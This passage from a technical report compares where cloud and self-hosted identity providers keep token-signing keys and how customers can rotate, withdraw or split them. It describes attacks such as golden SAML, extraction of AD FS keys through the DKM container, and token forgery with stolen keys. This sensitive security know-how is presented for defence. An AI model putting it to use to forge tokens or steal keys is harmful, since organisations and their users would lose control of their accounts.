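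These comparisons will not catch an intruder who gets GKE to issue a token normally, because all three logs will match. The company would have to notice that a service account had received a token for no good reason. The State Department caught Storm-0558 in a similar way, with a rule that flagged unusual mailbox access, after its staff had worked out what normal access looked like.

GKE turns on the issuance log by default for these clusters, but the customer has to make sure Cloud KMS is recording signatures. A customer who forgets could have no log to search, like the Commerce Department in 2023. Google keeps issuance entries for 400 days, but the Board wanted providers to keep records of key use for at least two years after a key expires. A customer who wants to meet that standard has to copy the entries elsewhere.

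Google's own systems write all these logs, so the customer still has to trust Google to some extent. Customers can cross-check some of the records, for instance by comparing Google's log of its employees' connections to the control plane with separate records of network connections and remote logins. Google also publishes attestations for the machine images it uses, which let customers check that the control plane started from one of them.

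### Replacing and withdrawing the key

Customers have to replace the signing key by hand because Cloud KMS cannot rotate this type of key automatically. Google Cloud's *Rotate customer-managed control plane CAs and keys* gives the procedure, which requires GKE version 1.35.2 or later. Customers on earlier versions could apparently choose their key but not replace it this way.

The administrator creates a new version of the key and adds it to the cluster's verification keys. The change can take up to ten minutes to reach every server, so the administrator waits until both versions appear in the key lists that GKE and the API server publish before configuring the cluster to sign with the new version. Tokens signed with the old version last an hour by default and 24 hours at most. After they expire, the administrator removes the old version from the verification keys, and the API server then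 rejects anything signed with it. Google suggests waiting a few more days before destroying the old version, in case something still depends on it.

In an emergency, the customer could remove the old verification key without waiting for tokens to expire. This would cut off a thief, but programs with old tokens would also lose access until they got new ones. In 2023, Microsoft's customers had to wait for Microsoft to remove its key.

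Google recommends replacing the signing key only in an emergency or if the organization's own rules require it. This advice seems too relaxed after Microsoft left a key from 2016 in use for years, especially since keys in Cloud KMS don't expire. An old key is less risky in an HSM, so a company that chose a software key has more reason to replace it regularly.

The customer can also stop all new signatures by disabling the key or removing GKE's permission to use it. Existing tokens would keep working until they expired. After that, the cluster's programs could no longer use them to reach the API server, and much of the customer's own system would stop. GKE doesn't prevent customers from deleting a key that a cluster is using, so this could also happen by accident.

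### What the customer gains

GKE has to be able to request signatures at any time, or the cluster would stop working. An intruder inside the control plane could therefore probably get a false token signed, just as with a provider-held key. The customer chooses the verification keys, but Google's software has to apply that choice, and the API server that checks tokens is part of the same control plane. An intruder who controlled that server could make it accept requests with no valid token.

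The customer is better off in other cases. If the key is in an HSM, an intruder who gets into the control plane can't copy the key and keep signing after Google removes them. The intruder would also have to tamper with Cloud KMS, a separate service, to hide the signatures. These protections matter more when systems outside the cluster accept its tokens, for example when a program exchanges one for a cloud access token. A thief with a copy of the key could then get into those systems without controlling the API server.

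Google keeps an internal backup of the cluster's database for emergencies. The customer can let GKE encrypt that backup but not decrypt it. Google then can't restore the database on the customer's behalf, which makes recovery much slower. The customer can't split signing permissions this way, because GKE needs a complete signature for every token.

Control plane authority is therefore worth considering for a company that wants to investigate misuse or cut off a key without waiting for Google. It gives much less protection against Google itself, because Google runs the control plane, the key service and the logs.

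### The external signer in open-source Kubernetes

Organizations that run their own Kubernetes control plane can keep the signing key entirely on their own equipment. The API server normally reads the key from a file when it starts. Kubernetes' *Support external signing of service account tokens* (2019) explains that somebody with privileged access to the server could copy the file, and that an administrator has to restart the API server to change the key.

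With an external signer, the API server sends the claims to a separate program through a local connection. That program gets a signature from an HSM or key service and returns it with the token's header. The API server checks that the header contains only the algorithm, the key's name and the token type, then assembles the token. The signer therefore can't change whom the token names. In the developers' test, the extra step added about a millisecond to each request, not counting the time a remote key service would take.

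The signer receives all the claims, whereas Cloud KMS receives only a hash. An organization could therefore write a signer that refuses suspicious requests, such as one for a service account that should not exist or a token that would last too long. An ordinary HSM cannot make this check. Kubernetes does not require it, so a basic signer would sign whatever the API server sent.

The external signer also supplies the list of verification keys that the API server trusts. The API server fetches this list periodically, and again whenever it receives a token signed with a key that isn't on its copy. Whoever controls the signer can therefore add trusted keys as well as sign with the existing one. Any program that can reach the connection between the API server and the signer may also be able to request signatures. Kubernetes relies on the operating system's file permissions to restrict access,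 and an operator who chooses a connection type without them has to make the signer verify callers.

GKE was the first integration that Kubernetes recorded for this interface. Google documents no way for customers to connect their own signers, and they can't do it themselves because the setting is on the API server, which Google runs. In principle, Google could allow it, and customers would then hold the signing key for a hosted cluster.

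Developers proposed the external signer for Kubernetes in January 2019. It first appeared as an experimental feature in version 1.32, reached beta in 1.34 and became stable in 1.36, which Kubernetes (2026) announced on April 22, 2026. The newsletter Last Week in Kubernetes Development attributed the move to stable partly to successful integrations by major cloud providers, but did not name the providers. Version 1.36 always includes the feature, but a cluster uses it only if the operator configures a signer.

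The main drawback is that the cluster now depends on another service. If the signer fails, the API server can't issue new tokens, which Kubernetes needs to start Pods and keep them running. If the API server restarts during the failure, it won't start again until the signer is back. The developers have suggested that the signer could give the API server a short-lived certificate, so that it could sign tokens by itself during a short outage. But the API server would again hold a key that can create tokens, and the external signer would no longer have a record of each token.

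## Self-hosted identity providers and federation into a cloud

An organization can also run the whole identity provider on its own servers. This gives it all four powers over the signing key for applications that it also runs. It must also do the protection and repair work that Microsoft, Okta or Google would otherwise do. Intruders have stolen signing keys from organizations that ran their own servers. Self-hosting changes much less for services such as Exchange Online, because the cloud provider accepts the organization's token and then issues its own.

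### Where three servers keep their keys

Keycloak is an open-source identity server, and Red Hat sells a supported version. It divides users and applications into realms, which are much like tenants. According to Red Hat's *Configuring realms*, Keycloak generates a key pair for each new realm. The administrator can instead upload a private key, or have Keycloak load one from a password-protected file on the server.

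Keycloak stores the keys it generates in its database. Securosys' *Keycloak* warns that anyone who gets into that database could sign tokens for any account in the realm. Securosys sells HSMs and so has an interest in the warning, but the risk is real because database administrators can usually read the database, and often so can the people who manage its backups.

Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) is part of Microsoft's Windows Server. Many companies list their staff and computers in Active Directory, which they run on their own premises, and AD FS lets those staff sign in to cloud services and other outside applications. AD FS encrypts its signing key and stores it in a configuration database. The key that decrypts it is in Active Directory, in the Distributed Key Manager (DKM) container, so an intruder who can read both the database and the container can recover the signing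 key.

AD FS runs under its own Windows account. Microsoft's *Token-Signing Certificates* says this account must have access to the private key. CISA's *Rotate Active Directory Federation Services (AD FS) Certificates* (2025) warns that an intruder who takes over this account, or any account with administrator rights on the server, may be able to extract the key.

Connect2id, a commercial identity server, also keeps its signing keys in a database, but encrypts them with a key that the operator supplies separately. A thief therefore needs the server's configuration as well as the database. Connect2id's *Key store configuration* prints the demonstration encryption key that comes with the product and tells customers to replace it before real use. If an operator doesn't replace it, anyone who steals the database can decrypt the signing keys.

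| Server | Default location of the signing key | Who can copy it | How the operator replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keycloak | Its database | Anyone who can read the database | By hand or with a script |
| AD FS | Configuration database, encrypted, and the Windows key store on the server | Administrators of the server or of the Windows domain, and the AD FS account | AD FS does it automatically |
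| Connect2id | Its database, encrypted | Anyone with both the database and the encryption key | Through a web interface |

### Attaching an HSM

All three servers can sign with a key in an HSM, but none does so by default. Keycloak has no built-in support for Thales' Luna HSMs. In the setup that Thales' *Keycloak* describes, the operator asks Thales for a plug-in, generates a key pair inside the HSM, and gives Keycloak the key's name and the HSM password. The operator then ranks the new key above the old one, and Keycloak sends its signing requests to the HSM. Securosys offers a similar plug-in for its own devices.

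Thales' instructions give the old software key the lowest priority but do not disable it. Keycloak can keep such keys available for checking earlier tokens, so relying parties may well keep accepting tokens signed with it. A thief with an old copy of the database could then forge tokens despite the HSM. The operator should disable the software key once the tokens it signed have expired.

The plug-in can also delay updates. Thales had tested it with Keycloak versions up to 26.1.4, whereas Keycloak released 26.6.0 in April 2026. In the set-up for older versions, Keycloak logs a warning that the plug-in uses an internal interface that "may change without notice". An operator could therefore have to choose between an urgent security fix and a version that the HSM vendor has tested.

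Microsoft recommends an HSM for AD FS but does not make one. Microsoft's *Best practices for securing Active Directory Federation Services* has operators create the certificates by following the HSM vendor's guide, then specify them when installing AD FS. Utimaco's *Add a Token Signing Certificate* requires operators to turn off automatic key replacement, because AD FS cannot use it with Utimaco's HSMs. Operators then have to create each new certificate themselves, wait until the organizations that accept their tokens have a copy, and switch to it manually.

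Connect2id's HSM mode involves a similar loss, because the server can no longer replace or revoke keys through its web interface. The operator instead creates keys on the device and gives them overlapping validity periods. If all the certificates have expired, the server logs an error and keeps signing with the key whose certificate expired last. This avoids locking everyone out, but it also means an expiry date alone does not stop a key from being used, as Microsoft found with its key from 2016. Connect2id also leaves some secrets outside the HSM, including one that protects session identifiers and authorization codes, and it does not intend operators to replace that one.

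Sign-in now depends on the HSM too. Thales says administrators lose access to Keycloak's console when the HSM is unreachable, and describes how to set up a second device to take over. Connect2id warns that an HSM too slow for the number of sign-ins will cause delays or errors.

In both set-ups the identity server has the HSM's password, so an intruder who controls the server can still request signatures. According to Ping Identity's *HSMs and ForgeRock software*, a server typically sends the HSM only a hash of the message, so the HSM doesn't receive the identity of the user named in the token. The same is true of Google's Cloud KMS.

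### Gaps and flaws in Keycloak

In *NIST IR 8587 (Initial Public Draft) analysis*, Łaskawiec (January 2026), a member of the Keycloak community, compared Keycloak with NIST's draft recommendations on protecting tokens and found two gaps. Keycloak could not replace its signing keys automatically, although an operator could script the replacement and a developer had already submitted code to add the feature. It also lacked a token status list, a published list of revoked tokens that relying parties can check. Łaskawiec otherwise thought Keycloak had all the necessary building blocks.

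Alexander Schwartz, a Keycloak maintainer at IBM, replied that Keycloak can already end sessions and revoke single tokens, and that a full history of tokens would need a lot of storage. The storage objection would also apply to stateful tokens like Google's, which depend on such a record. A small organization that hosts its own server is unlikely to build that defense itself.

Łaskawiec did not mention where Keycloak keeps its keys, though NIST had asked for comments on key protection and isolation. Storing them in a database, as Keycloak does by default, seems at least as serious a gap as the other two. Manual key replacement is a more familiar problem. Red Hat suggests creating new keys every three to six months and removing the old ones a month or two later, but an operator without a script has to remember to do this.

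The operator also has to install security fixes, and Keycloak has needed several in 2026. The Hamburg branch of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, uses a tool that automatically proposes updates. One proposal, *Update dependency org.keycloak:keycloak-parent to v26.5.7*, reproduces Keycloak's release notes, which include a fix for CVE-2026-4282. That flaw allowed attackers to gain privileges with forged authorization codes. Dana's payroll application exchanges an authorization code for her token, so an attacker could presumably have used a forged code to obtain a genuine token without access to the signing key.

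Corgea's *Keycloak has an Improper Verification of Cryptographic Signature issue* describes another flaw, in which Keycloak could accept unsigned claims inside an application's encrypted sign-in request even if the operator had required a signature. An HSM would not have prevented either attack.

Operators now have less reason to skip Keycloak updates for fear of downtime. Version 26.6, which Keycloak (2026) released on April 8, lets them update their servers one at a time without interrupting sign-ins, as long as they stay within the same minor version.

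### An AD FS flaw that exposed signing keys

In July 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw that could expose the private keys AD FS signs with. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-56155* (2026) explains that the permissions on the DKM container could be too loose. An attacker who could read the container could then decrypt the keys. *Actively Exploited Privilege Escalation in Microsoft Active Directory Federation Services*, an advisory from the security consultancy 1898 & Co., reports that attackers were using the flaw before Microsoft had a fix. CISA gave federal agencies two weeks to deal with it.

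Microsoft's July update could detect loose permissions, but it corrected them only at an administrator's request. Since October 13 the update has corrected them automatically, if the organization installs it. On some older installations the correction fails until an administrator grants AD FS more permissions. When Mollema reported the flaw in Entra in 2025, Microsoft fixed it for every customer within three days.

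The corrected permissions still let the domain's administrators, Windows itself and the AD FS account access the container. They also do not stop someone from using a key they have already copied. Microsoft's instructions do not tell administrators to replace the signing certificate afterwards, but an organization that finds loose permissions should probably do so, since its logs may not show who read the container.

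### Golden SAML and the SolarWinds campaign

In 2017, researchers at the security company CyberArk described how an attacker could forge tokens with a stolen AD FS key, a technique they called golden SAML. It became widely known three years later through the SolarWinds campaign. Intruders whom the US government linked to Russia's foreign intelligence service hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network management software and used it to enter many customers' networks. In some of those networks, they stole the AD FS signing certificate with its private key, then forged SAML tokens to enter the victims' cloud services.

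The SolarWinds intruders therefore did not need Microsoft's signing key to read mail in Microsoft's cloud. The customers had configured that cloud to trust tokens from their own servers, and the intruders had those servers' signing keys. *Detecting and Mitigating Microsoft Active Directory Compromises*, which CISA, NSA and allied agencies published in September 2024, says attackers have used the technique many times since.

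According to the agencies, the thief must first get administrator access to an AD FS server, usually through the AD FS account or another privileged account. The thief then collects the encrypted signing certificate, the DKM key that decrypts it and a list of the services that trust the server. With these, the thief can impersonate any user at any of those services. Splunk's *A Golden SAML Journey* points out that the attack works with almost any SAML provider, so replacing AD FS with Keycloak would not prevent it.

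An organization has some chance of detecting the theft. AD FS logs the export of a private key, and Active Directory can log each read of the DKM key, which it stores in a field meant for thumbnail photographs. The organization can later look for forged tokens by comparing sign-ins at the cloud service with AD FS's records of the tokens it issued, much as Rogers suggested to Okta's customers.

Golden SAML still works. *The 'Ghost' in the Database* (Mathew, 2026) describes a recent test in which the security company Mandiant attacked a client's systems with permission. Mandiant's team decrypted the signing key in the AD FS database, but Entra rejected the tokens they made with it because the client's staff had replaced the certificate by hand without updating the database. The team then found the current key in the Windows key store on the same server, forged a token for a Global Administrator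 and gained full control of the client's Microsoft 365 tenant.

Careless manual replacement does not seem to have caused the exposure, although Mathew warns that it can leave the current key exposed in this way. By Mathew's own account, AD FS also puts its key in the Windows store after an automatic replacement. If anything, the outdated database delayed the attackers. The more useful finding is that an intruder with full control of the server can take the key without touching the AD FS program or the parts of Windows that security software watches most closely. Windows can log access to the files involved, but only if the operator has turned this on.

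### What US agencies advise about AD FS

CISA and its partner agencies recommend protecting AD FS as strictly as the servers that run Active Directory. They advise running it on a dedicated server, giving access to fewer people than administer the domain, and encrypting backups. AD FS should run under an account with a long password that Windows changes every 30 days. The agencies also advise replacing the signing certificate every 12 months, or immediately after a suspected break-in.

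If the certificate is stolen, the organization has to replace it twice. Microsoft's *Emergency rotation of the AD FS certificates* explains that Entra keeps information about both the current and previous certificates, so after one replacement the stolen certificate might still let someone in. The second replacement removes it from Entra. The organization must also remove the old certificate from AD FS and manually send the new one to any partner whose software cannot download it. Sign-ins may be interrupted until every partner has the new certificate.

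For organizations that connect AD FS to a cloud, CISA (2024) advises keeping the most privileged cloud accounts out of the federation. These "cloud-only" accounts sign in directly to the cloud, which does not accept tokens from the organization's server for them. If Mandiant's client had done this for all its Global Administrators, the forged token could have named only a less powerful user. However, cloud-only accounts depend entirely on the provider's sign-in system and its keys.

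CISA also recommends that agencies leave federation over time and make the cloud service their main means of signing in, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. Microsoft's *Migrate from federation to cloud authentication* recommends that customers test the change in stages before they switch whole domains. Microsoft has a commercial interest in moving customers to Entra, but CISA doesn't, and it recommends the move despite Storm-0558.

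### A neglected server and an isolated one

Supporters of self-hosting can reply that these failures involved ordinary Windows servers with keys in software, and that a dedicated server with its key in an HSM and only a few administrators is much harder to attack. Mathew agrees on the main point, because an HSM completely prevents the method that Mandiant used. In the SolarWinds campaign, HSMs would have forced the intruders to stay on each victim's server to get false tokens signed.

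Having many separate keys can also limit the damage from a single theft. With one stolen key, Storm-0558 could have reached almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world. The SolarWinds intruders stole keys from several organizations. The same software update had let them into all of those networks, but they still had to break into each organization's AD FS server to get its key.

The reply is weaker for AD FS than for other servers. AD FS needs a connection to a working Active Directory server and relies on it for information about users. An intruder who controls the directory can reset Dana's password and sign in as Dana, however well the signing key is protected. An intruder who controls AD FS may also be able to add their own trusted server without copying the key, which the agencies list among the changes to watch for. Keycloak can run without Active Directory, using its own list of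 users, so an organization can isolate it more thoroughly.

The strongest objection to self-hosting is that isolating the signing keys well takes skilled people, and most organizations have few of them. Somebody has to watch the logs, test the HSM plug-in against each new version and be available when sign-in fails at night. Microsoft calls prompt updating the most important security measure for AD FS, and the DKM flaw suggests why. A bank that already runs HSMs can reasonably do this work. For a company that would put Keycloak on a spare machine with the default database, a hosted provider is probably safer, despite Microsoft's record.

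### How Microsoft's cloud handles a customer's token

Suppose Dana's company runs AD FS and has federated its email domain with Entra. Entra now trusts AD FS to sign in anyone with an address in that domain. When Dana opens her mailbox, the following happens:

1. Exchange Online sends her browser to Entra, which recognizes the company's domain and sends the browser on to AD FS.
2. AD FS checks her password against Active Directory, and perhaps a second factor.
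3. AD FS writes a SAML token that names her, signs it with the company's key and returns it through her browser to Entra.
4. Entra checks the signature against the certificate it has stored for the domain. It can then apply the company's cloud access rules and ask for a second factor of its own.
5. Entra issues a new token, signed with Microsoft's platform key.
6. Exchange Online checks Microsoft's signature and opens the mailbox.

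Entra checks the company's signature on the SAML token and then issues its own token, signed with Microsoft's key. Exchange Online checks only Microsoft's signature. A thief with the company's key can forge a SAML token and start at step 3, while a thief with Microsoft's key can go straight to step 6, as Storm-0558 did. Federation therefore adds the company's key to the keys that can be used to open Dana's mailbox, without removing Microsoft's.

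Unlike the other thief, the thief with the company's key has to pass through Entra, which logs the sign-in and can apply its own checks. Whether golden SAML gets past second factors and access rules depends on how the company has set up Entra, though Mathew writes that it bypasses them altogether. By default or by choice, Entra may accept the AD FS token's claim that Dana has already used a second factor. Microsoft offers a setting that makes Entra reject that claim and ask for a second factor itself wherever the company's access rules require one, so a forged SAML token does not get the thief past those rules. Microsoft advises against relying on this setting if the company gets its second factor from another vendor.

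Withdrawing the company's key does not end access that the thief has already gained. Entra may have issued the thief a refresh token, which a program can exchange for new access tokens without another sign-in. Microsoft signed or issued those tokens itself, so they do not depend on the AD FS certificate. CISA and Microsoft tell victims to revoke refresh tokens as a separate step.

Anyone with enough rights in the company's Entra tenant can also change which certificate Entra trusts for the domain. An intruder with those rights could install their own certificate without involving the company's HSM. Microsoft recommends an alert for every change to the federation settings.

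Companies have other reasons to federate. CISA mentions that an organization can keep its sign-in rules on its own premises and record all sign-ins in one log. It lists running costs and slower sign-ins for remote staff as drawbacks. The benefits may justify federation, but federation doesn't protect a company from a stolen Microsoft key. If a company uses AD FS only to reach Microsoft 365, CISA's advice to move sign-in to the cloud is sound, because the move removes one of the keys an attacker could use to open the mailboxes.

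A company can keep passwords on its premises without a signing key. With pass-through authentication, an employee types her password into Entra's page, and Entra passes it to a small program on the company's network that checks it against Active Directory. This process uses no SAML token, so there is no AD FS key to steal. CISA warns that an intruder who controls the directory could still use it to get into the cloud, and recommends adding a second factor in the cloud after the on-premises check.

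### Workload identity federation

Programs need access to cloud services too. Companies used to give each program a password or a private key for the cloud, but these leak easily. With workload identity federation, the program presents a token it already has from another system, and the cloud exchanges it for a cloud token.

Suppose the payroll program runs in a Kubernetes cluster on the company's premises and needs to read a file in cloud storage. An administrator first tells the cloud which issuer to trust, which program's tokens to accept from it, and what that program may do. The administrator also gives the cloud a way to get the cluster's verification keys, usually the address where the cluster publishes them. The cluster then signs a short-lived token that names the payroll program as its subject and the cloud as its audience. The program sends this token to the cloud's token service,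 which checks the signature, issuer, subject and audience. If everything matches, the service returns a cloud token, which the program uses to read the file.

This is the same exchange as Dana's. The company can keep the cluster's signing key in its own HSM, through the external signer that Kubernetes now supports, but the file store still accepts tokens signed by the provider. Amazon's cloud returns temporary credentials instead of a signed token, but Amazon still issues and checks them. Someone who stole the cluster's key could get cloud tokens for any program the administrator had listed, with that program's permissions, while someone who could sign as the provider could make cloud tokens directly, without the exchange.

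The company may also trust a key that neither it nor the cloud provider holds. For example, developers often have programs on GitHub, a platform for sharing and building software, exchange tokens in this way. GitHub signs the tokens for all its customers with its own key. As with Google's ID tokens, an outsider can easily get a genuine GitHub token, so the cloud also has to check that the token names the company's project.

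Even with these extra keys, the exchange usually improves security. The program no longer has a permanent secret that someone could copy into an email, and the company can end the arrangement by deleting the trust configured in the cloud.

Keycloak can also perform the exchange in the other direction, so that the customer's server issues the final token. In version 26.5, Keycloak (2026) let programs identify themselves with Kubernetes tokens instead of stored secrets. It also previewed a feature that accepts tokens from an outside issuer and returns Keycloak's own, which became one of the main features of version 26.6. Applications behind Keycloak then check only the customer's signature. However, anyone who has the outside issuer's key can still get a token from Keycloak, within the limits the administrator has set.

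A flaw in this feature, CVE-2026-1486, meant that Keycloak did not check whether an administrator had disabled an outside issuer. Someone who had stolen the issuer's key could therefore keep signing statements that Keycloak would exchange for valid tokens, even after an administrator who suspected the theft had disabled the issuer.

### Applications that trust only the customer's server

Self-hosting does remove the provider's key when the company also runs the relying party. Suppose Dana's payroll application runs on the company's own server and accepts tokens only from the company's Keycloak server. A forged token with Microsoft's or Google's signature would fail because the application does not have their verification keys. AD FS can work this way too. Microsoft's documentation describes applications that sign users in directly with AD FS, without going through Entra.

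The company can also respond to a suspected key theft without waiting for a vendor. Red Hat's procedure is to create a new key, remove the stolen one immediately, and use Keycloak to send each application a notice to reject tokens issued before that moment. The notice also makes applications download the new verification keys without waiting for their daily refresh. It reaches only applications with an address for such messages registered in Keycloak, so the company should set these up in advance. Everyone then has to sign in again.

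Some outside applications come close to this. A business application such as Salesforce can trust a company's AD FS server directly, so a stolen Entra key could not be used to sign in to it. The application's vendor still controls any other way to sign in and what happens afterward, including the sessions. Mathew warns that a thief with the AD FS key could enter every application that trusts that key, whether or not Microsoft runs the application.

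A company can easily undo this arrangement by accident. Keycloak can let users sign in with an account from another provider, such as Google or Entra. If the company turns this on, Keycloak accepts the other provider's token and then signs its own for the payroll application. Someone with that provider's signing key may then be able to get into the application again, even though it still trusts only Keycloak.

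A company that runs Keycloak on a rented machine in Microsoft's or Google's cloud probably still manages that machine with tokens that the cloud provider signs. An intruder who could forge an administrator's token might copy the machine's disk, and with Keycloak's default settings the signing key is on that disk or in the database beside it. An HSM on the company's premises would prevent the intruder from copying the key, but not from using it through the machine. To avoid depending on the provider's keys at all, the company has to run the application, the identity server and the tools for administering both on systems that do not accept the provider's tokens.

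## OpenPubkey and other designs that require a second signature

When a company federates its email domain with Entra, a forger can open an employee's mailbox with either the company's signing key or Microsoft's. In other designs, the relying party requires signatures from two separate parties, so a forger needs both keys. OpenPubkey, an open-source protocol, can work this way with existing identity providers, but its second signer is optional, so the relying party must require that signer's signature.

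### Either key or both

Suppose an intruder has a 2% chance (p) each year of gaining use of the provider's signing key and a 5% chance (q) of gaining use of the company's. Both figures are invented.

| What a forger needs | Formula | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The provider's key, the only one accepted | p | 2% |
| Either key | 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) | 6.9% |
| Both keys, if they fail independently | pq | 0.1% |

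The risk more than triples if the relying party accepts the company's key as an alternative to the provider's, but falls to a twentieth of what it was if the relying party requires both keys.

The last row assumes that the two keys fail independently, which is hard to achieve. Even if they tend to fail together, the chance of losing both cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual chances, here 2%. Requiring a second key does not make forgery easier, as long as relying parties check both signatures properly.

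### How OpenPubkey gets a user's key into a token

An ordinary ID token identifies Dana but doesn't contain a key that belongs to her, so anyone who copies it may be able to use it. OpenPubkey adds a key that her device generates. BastionZero, a remote-access company now part of Cloudflare, developed the protocol, and it became a Linux Foundation project in 2023.

The method depends on the nonce, which the provider copies from the sign-in request into the token. According to the OpenPubkey project's description, a sign-in goes like this:

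1. Dana's device generates a new key pair and a random value.
2. It computes a hash, or fingerprint: nonce = SHA3-256(public key, algorithm, random value). It sends the result to the provider in an ordinary sign-in request.
3. The provider authenticates Dana and signs an ID token that contains her identity and the nonce. To the provider, the nonce looks like any other random string.
4. The device attaches the public key, algorithm and random value to the token, then adds a second signature with Dana's private key. The project calls the result a PK token.
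5. The relying party checks the provider's signature, recomputes the hash from the attached values, compares it with the nonce, and checks Dana's signature.

Nobody can feasibly find a different key that produces the same hash, so the provider's signature ties Dana to that one key. Someone who copies the token but not the private key cannot sign requests as Dana. The provider needs no new software, and the project lists Google, Microsoft, Okta and Keycloak as compatible.

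The relying party also has to check which application requested the token. Any application that offers Google sign-in chooses its own nonce, so a malicious one could use the nonce to commit to its own key when Dana signs in, then pose as Dana elsewhere. OpenPubkey therefore requires relying parties to accept tokens only from trusted applications. *OIDC²* (2023), which proposes a rival design, objects that users can't easily tell which applications to trust, and that this requirement limits OpenPubkey to a small set of services. The objection is fair for messages between strangers, but it matters much less inside a company, where an administrator can write the list of trusted applications once.

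The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, is working on a standard for something similar. In its September draft, *OpenID Connect Key Binding* (2026), the provider knowingly puts the user's public key in the token. The foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Implementer's Draft of OpenID Connect Key Binding* (2026) opened a 45-day review in July, with a vote to follow.

### The provider can still impersonate Dana

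Dana now holds a private key that the provider has never had, but this does not stop a thief who has the provider's key. The thief generates a key pair, computes the matching nonce, writes an ID token that names Dana and signs it with the stolen key. The token passes every check in step 5, and the relying party has no earlier key to compare it with, because Dana's real device also makes a new key each time.

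Ethan Heilman, one of the protocol's designers, describes this attack in *OpenPubkey (Augmenting OpenID Connect with User held Signing Keys)* (2023). The proposed remedy is an additional party called the MFA-cosigner (MFA is multi-factor authentication). The cosigner authenticates Dana separately, for example with a hardware key registered to her, and adds its own signature to her PK token. A relying party that requires the cosigner's signature will reject a token that has only the provider's.

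A thief with Google's key can forge the ID token, but the cosigner requires Dana's hardware key before it signs. Stealing the cosigner's key instead would let the thief forge its signature, but not the ID token from Google. Heilman concludes that the system stays secure if either key is compromised. If Dana's company ran the cosigner, it would hold a signing key that a forger would need, which is what many buyers probably hope "bring your own key" means.

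The cosigner is less developed than the rest of OpenPubkey. The project's code includes an example cosigner that runs on the developer's own computer, so a company would probably have to build much of a production service itself.

OpenPubkey also has no cosigner for programs, according to its FAQ, presumably because a program has no hardware key to touch. Programs can use the basic protocol. GitHub's tokens for programs contain no nonce, so the program puts the hash in the audience field, whose value it can choose. OpenPubkey then replaces GitHub's signature with a mathematical proof that GitHub signed the token, so that nobody can extract the original token and present it to another service. Anyone with GitHub's signing key could still impersonate the program.

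### opkssh

The most practical use of OpenPubkey so far is opkssh, a tool for logging in to servers over SSH, the standard protocol for remote administration. With ordinary SSH, each user has a long-lived private key and each server has a list of the public keys it accepts. Heilman's *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)* quotes SSH's inventor, Tatu Ylonen, as saying that many organizations have far more obsolete keys on these lists than they have employees, and that about 10% of the keys give administrator access.

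With opkssh, Dana runs a login command that opens her browser for an ordinary company sign-in and gives her a key that expires after 24 hours by default. Her SSH software sends the PK token to the server inside an SSH certificate, in a field that can hold any data. A small program on the server checks the token and looks for her email address on the list of permitted users. Administrators install that program and add two lines to the server's settings, without changing SSH itself.

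Cloudflare made opkssh open source in March 2025, and volunteers have updated it often since. By late October 2026 the latest version was 0.19.1, according to the *opkssh* package page of Debian, a Linux distribution. The *opkssh* page (2025) on FreshPorts, a catalog of packages for the FreeBSD operating system, lists version 0.17.0.

Heilman presents it as an advantage that opkssh trusts only the identity provider, and the announcement does not mention a cosigner. A company that moves from ordinary SSH keys to opkssh therefore gives anyone with the provider's signing key a new way into its servers. This is probably still a good trade for a company with thousands of forgotten SSH keys. If a company worries mainly about a stolen provider key, opkssh is worse than ordinary SSH keys unless the company adds a cosigner and a server-side check that requires one.

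The company also has to delete the old public keys from each server's ordinary list, because the server keeps accepting them until then.

### A second factor that the provider can skip

Entra's external MFA, previously called external authentication methods, also involves a second party, since it lets a company use another vendor's second factor. However, the vendor's signature never reaches the relying party. AdminDroid's *External MFA in Microsoft Entra* dates the feature's general release to March 2026 and says that users' identities stay in Entra, unlike with federation.

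If Dana's company uses it, she types her password into Entra's page. Entra then sends her browser to the other vendor, which checks her hardware key and reports the result to Entra. According to Petri's *Microsoft Makes External MFA Generally Available in Microsoft Entra ID*, this exchange uses OpenID Connect, and Entra still enforces the company's access rules. Entra then signs a token, and, as with federation, Exchange Online checks only that token.

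A thief with Microsoft's signing key can therefore skip the other vendor's check. Microsoft could change this by making Exchange Online also require the vendor's signature, but customers can't make that change themselves.

### Splitting one key among several servers

Threshold signing requires several parties to cooperate, but the relying party still checks only one signature. A group of n servers generates a signing key together, and each server gets only a share of it. Signing a token takes at least t servers, so an intruder who controls fewer than t cannot sign one. Each participating server computes a partial signature, and these combine into an ordinary signature that verifies under a single public key.

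In *Attribute-based Single Sign-On*, Frederiksen, Hesse and colleagues built such a system for sign-in. Their servers also check facts about users, such as whether they are over 18, without any server learning their date of birth. The tokens use standard formats and signature types, so a website can check them with its existing software.

The servers can replace their shares from time to time while the public key stays the same, which makes old stolen shares useless. An intruder who controls a server during the replacement can steal both its old share and its new one, so Frederiksen and colleagues' security proof allows at most t − 1 compromised servers across two consecutive periods, and no more than half of all servers.

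The system ran on servers in data centers in several countries. For many of the policies tested, a user got a token in less than a second. For most policies, each processor core could handle between 10 and 99 checks a second. Both figures include the private checks on users' attributes, so signing alone would presumably be faster. Dana would hardly notice the delay, but at those rates a platform that issued 1,000 tokens a second would need roughly 10 to 100 cores on every server, if every server took part each time.

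Threshold signing gives the customer control only if the provider doesn't hold enough shares to sign alone. If Microsoft ran all n servers, it could still sign anything, although an intruder would have to break into several machines. If Microsoft and Dana's company each held one of two required shares, neither could sign alone. The company's server would also have to authenticate Dana itself, because adding its part to every request it received would protect very little. *PASTA* describes a threshold design for passwords in which the servers jointly check the password before they create a token. Microsoft, Okta, Auth0, Google and Transmit Security do not appear to offer customers a share of a token-signing key.

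In *On the design of Survivable Distributed Passwordless Authentication and Single Sign-On*, Ferretti, Magnanini and colleagues propose a design in which several servers each sign their own statement, and the relying party accepts the user only if enough statements are valid. The user touches a hardware key once, however many servers take part, and the design is meant to work with hardware keys already on the market. They had not yet measured its performance.

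### How two keys fail together

The 0.1% in the first table is based on the assumption that stealing one key does not help an intruder steal the other. If half of the intruders who steal the provider's key also steal the cosigner's, the chance of losing both is 2% × 50% = 1%, ten times as high.

A company could easily create such a link by accident. As with a self-hosted Keycloak server, a thief with Microsoft's key may be able to take over a cosigner that runs in Microsoft's cloud or whose administrators sign in through Entra. If the cosigner requires only a provider's token to register a user's first hardware key, a forger can also register one in Dana's name before she does.

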